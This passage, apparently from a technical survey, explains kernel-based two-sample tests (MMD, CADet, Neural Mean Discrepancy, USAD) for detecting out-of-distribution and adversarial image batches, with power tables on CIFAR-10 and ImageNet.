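with $x$ from $P$ and $y$ from $Q$. The test therefore compares only the average normalised features. This kernel is not characteristic, but the features were good enough to make even this simple comparison powerful. The table gives the share of tests that distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1 at the 5% level.

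| Images per sample | Contrastive features | Features trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| 200 | 70.2% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 15.4% | 10.3% |

The contrastive features did better with 500 images than Liu and colleagues' trained kernel did with 2,000. However, the contrastive network had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet, while the other methods used no outside data. Comparing the two columns is more informative, although that comparison also covers only one pair of datasets.

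For batches of 3 to 20 images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues modified the permutation test used to judge whether an MMD value is large. The standard test shuffles the new images with the reference images, so OOD images also enter the shuffled groups and make their MMD values more variable, which can hide a real difference when there are only a handful of images. The modified test still compares the new batch with one set of ordinary images, but it shuffles that set only with another ordinary set. This needs twice as many reference images and loses the permutation test's exact guarantee on false alarms, which depends on shuffling the new images with the reference images.

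The table gives the AUROC of the modified test with contrastive features. ImageNet-O contains images from unfamiliar classes, chosen because a classifier labelled them with high confidence. The iNaturalist images show only plants, and the adversarial images come from a standard attack that changes the pixels in several small steps.

| Images in batch | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
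| 3 | 65.3% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 99.2% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The modification helped most on small adversarial batches. With three images per batch, ordinary shuffling gave an AUROC of 35.2%, so adversarial batches tended to get less suspicious scores than non-adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10.1, where the samples were larger, the modified version was slightly worse than ordinary shuffling.

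The iNaturalist result partly reflects how similar the plants in a batch are to one another. All the images in these batches also came from the OOD set, a condition that Guille-Escuret and colleagues consider unrealistic.

They therefore derived a score for a single image, which they call CADet. It makes several random alterations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of the image and combines two averages:

$$S(x) = \text{mean similarity among the } x_i + \gamma \cdot \text{mean similarity between the } x_i \text{ and held-out images}$$

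The number $\gamma$ weights the second average, which also uses altered versions of the held-out images. A low score marks the image as OOD. The second average resembles KDE with cosine similarity as the kernel. The first has no counterpart in KDE and relies on the network having been trained to recognise altered versions of ordinary images. If the network produces dissimilar features for an image's altered versions, the image is probably unlike the training images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that the score beat existing detectors of adversarial ImageNet images and matched existing detectors of unfamiliar classes on ImageNet-O and iNaturalist, without using any OOD images for tuning.

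*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also compares averages, but separately for each channel of a classifier. The method subtracts the channel's average activation on the training data from its average activation on the input, and a small classifier turns these differences into a score. A single image is enough to compute an average because it activates each channel at many positions. The method requires little computation because many networks already store average activations for batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Like the cosine kernel, it cannot detect differences between distributions that leave these averages unchanged.

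### Why small batches are difficult

Zhou and colleagues found that an MMD test on classifier features loses power as batches get smaller. It detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute the decline to MMD being mainly sensitive to shifts in the mean embedding and insensitive to changes in spread. In their experiment, the features of adversarial images were clearly more spread out than those of ordinary images, yet the MMD values of adversarial and ordinary batches overlapped considerably.

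In theory, MMD with a characteristic kernel can detect any change in spread if the sample is large enough, because the change also shifts the mean embedding. But in a small sample, that shift can be small compared with chance variation. Suppose ordinary images have 64 independent features with standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the standard deviation to 1.1 without changing the means. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 8 and 50 images per sample, the squared MMD is 0.0036, about 1.4 times its chance variation, so the test would miss the change more often than not. With 200 images per sample, it would be 5.5 times the chance variation, and the test would nearly always detect the change.

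A statistic aimed at spread needs fewer images. Zhou and colleagues define the spread of a distribution as

$$V_P = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x) - \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $k$ is a kernel on the features. With a Gaussian kernel, this is 1 minus the average similarity within the distribution. Their variance discrepancy is $(V_P - V_Q)^2$. In the example, the average similarity falls from 0.37 to 0.30. With 50 images per sample this is about 5.3 times the chance variation, so a test on spread would almost always detect the attack that MMD tends to miss.

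The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, is based on how stable each image's features are. Zhou and colleagues make 200 copies of each image with slight random noise, compute the features of every copy, and calculate the covariance matrix of those features. They expect adversarial images to have less stable features because many lie near a boundary between classes. The statistic is the squared MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference images and those of the new batch.

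The combined test, USAD, puts the two statistics in a vector $T$ and calculates $T^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} T$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance of the two statistics across pairs of ordinary samples. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance from zero, and it gives less weight to a statistic that is noisy or largely repeats the other. A permutation test sets the threshold.

The table gives the power of five tests against a multi-step attack that changes CIFAR-10 pixel values by up to 4 on a 0 to 255 scale. Every image in the batch is adversarial.

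| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' MMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD with two kernels combined | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Covariance under noise | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Spread | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All of USAD's advantage in this experiment comes from the spread statistic. But using two combined kernels more than doubled the power of MMD with ten images, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' claim that the choice of kernel is not the main problem.

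The noise statistic is useful for attacks that hardly affect spread. Against a one-step attack on an ImageNet vision transformer, the spread test detected between 53% and 81% of batches of 50, depending on the size of the change, and the noise test detected all of them. The noise test needs far more computation because a batch of 50 requires 10,000 noisy copies. On ImageNet, one USAD test took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for spread alone.

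Very small changes are still hard to detect. When attacks on the CIFAR-10 network could change each value by only 1 step, USAD detected 22% to 81% of batches of 50. Adding ordinary MMD to the combination did not help, and in one such experiment it lowered the power from 77% to 61%, probably because MMD added more noise than information.

An attacker who knows the test can also reduce its power. Zhou and colleagues made the attack minimise the test statistic while still fooling the classifier. With ten images, the power of the spread test fell from 100% to 18.6%, but USAD still detected 81.8% of the batches. A slower attack that also kept each image close to the original reduced USAD's power to 44.8%, even with 50 images. A recent detector for single images caught none of the images from that attack.

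Evading the test may make an attack less effective against the classifier. When Gao and colleagues attacked their test and the classifier together, 61% of the altered images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack.

These results may not hold for pictures of unknown objects. Zhou and colleagues chose both statistics based on properties of adversarial images and did not test them on unfamiliar classes. Unknown objects may have stable features and an ordinary amount of spread.

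### When most of the batch is ordinary

An attacker's images usually arrive mixed with ordinary ones. The table shows how the share of adversarial images in batches of 50 affects the test's power, using the same 4-step attack on CIFAR-10.

| Adversarial share | Gao and colleagues' MMD | Spread | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
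| 20% | 5.2% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

At a 20% share, Gao and colleagues' test raised hardly more alarms than it did on ordinary batches. Spread alone did much better than USAD, so adding the noise statistic worsens detection when it contributes little.

The spread of a mixed batch depends on more than the spread of its parts. If a fraction $\eta$ of the batch comes from an adversarial distribution $A$ and the rest from $P$, Zhou and colleagues show that

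$$V_Q = (1-\eta)V_P + \eta V_A + \eta(1-\eta)\,\text{MMD}^2(P,A)$$

The last term is the extra spread from having two different groups in one batch. It usually helps detection, but it can cancel a decrease in spread. Suppose $P$ is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the bandwidth is 1, and 73% of the batch consists of copies of one distant value. The average similarity within the batch is then 0.577, the same as for ordinary data, so the variance discrepancy is zero. The squared MMD is 0.85, which even a small sample would reveal, so the spread test cannot replace MMD in general.

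If the other quantities stay roughly constant, halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size for the same power. The effective sample size is $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with small shares, the reference set had 100 images, so the effective size stayed below 100 however large the batch was. The table shows USAD's power against a stronger attack, with changes of up to 8 steps.

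| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

A larger reference set should raise these figures, but rare attacks would still need very large batches. By the rule above, detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 10% share is detected in a batch of 1,000 takes 100 times the effective sample size, or about 18,000 images each in the batch and the reference set.

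Zhou and colleagues also split each statistic into contributions from the individual images, so that after an alarm an operator can first inspect the images that contributed most. The guarantee on false alarms applies only to the whole batch, and they leave the analysis of this ranking to later work.

### Alarms about harmless changes

An operator usually wants to know whether a shift is likely to harm the classifier's performance, not whether two distributions are exactly equal. Zhou and colleagues tested their two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, which they treated as a harmless shift. With batches of 50 and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the spread test flagged 9.75% of the batches and the noise test 7.77%.

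With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, both tests still detected over 99.5% of fully adversarial batches. Those batches were easy to detect, however. A batch with only a few adversarial images may differ less from the reference set than CIFAR-10.1 does, in which case a threshold that accepts CIFAR-10.1 would also accept the attack.

It is also questionable whether CIFAR-10.1 is harmless, since classifiers are less accurate on it and an operator might want to know about that.

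Larger batches make unwanted alarms more frequent, as the tests of CIFAR-10.1 with contrastive features showed. With a batch of 18,000, large enough to detect a 1% share of adversarial images, the test would probably also detect slight changes in lighting or in the mix of classes. A larger batch alone therefore cannot make the test suitable for detecting rare attacks in a stream whose ordinary images also change.

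Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether two distributions are close instead of whether they are equal, so that the test raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds some tolerance. An operator could set the tolerance from past batches they consider acceptable. But the tolerance would apply to a kernel distance, and two shifts with the same kernel distance can affect a classifier very differently.
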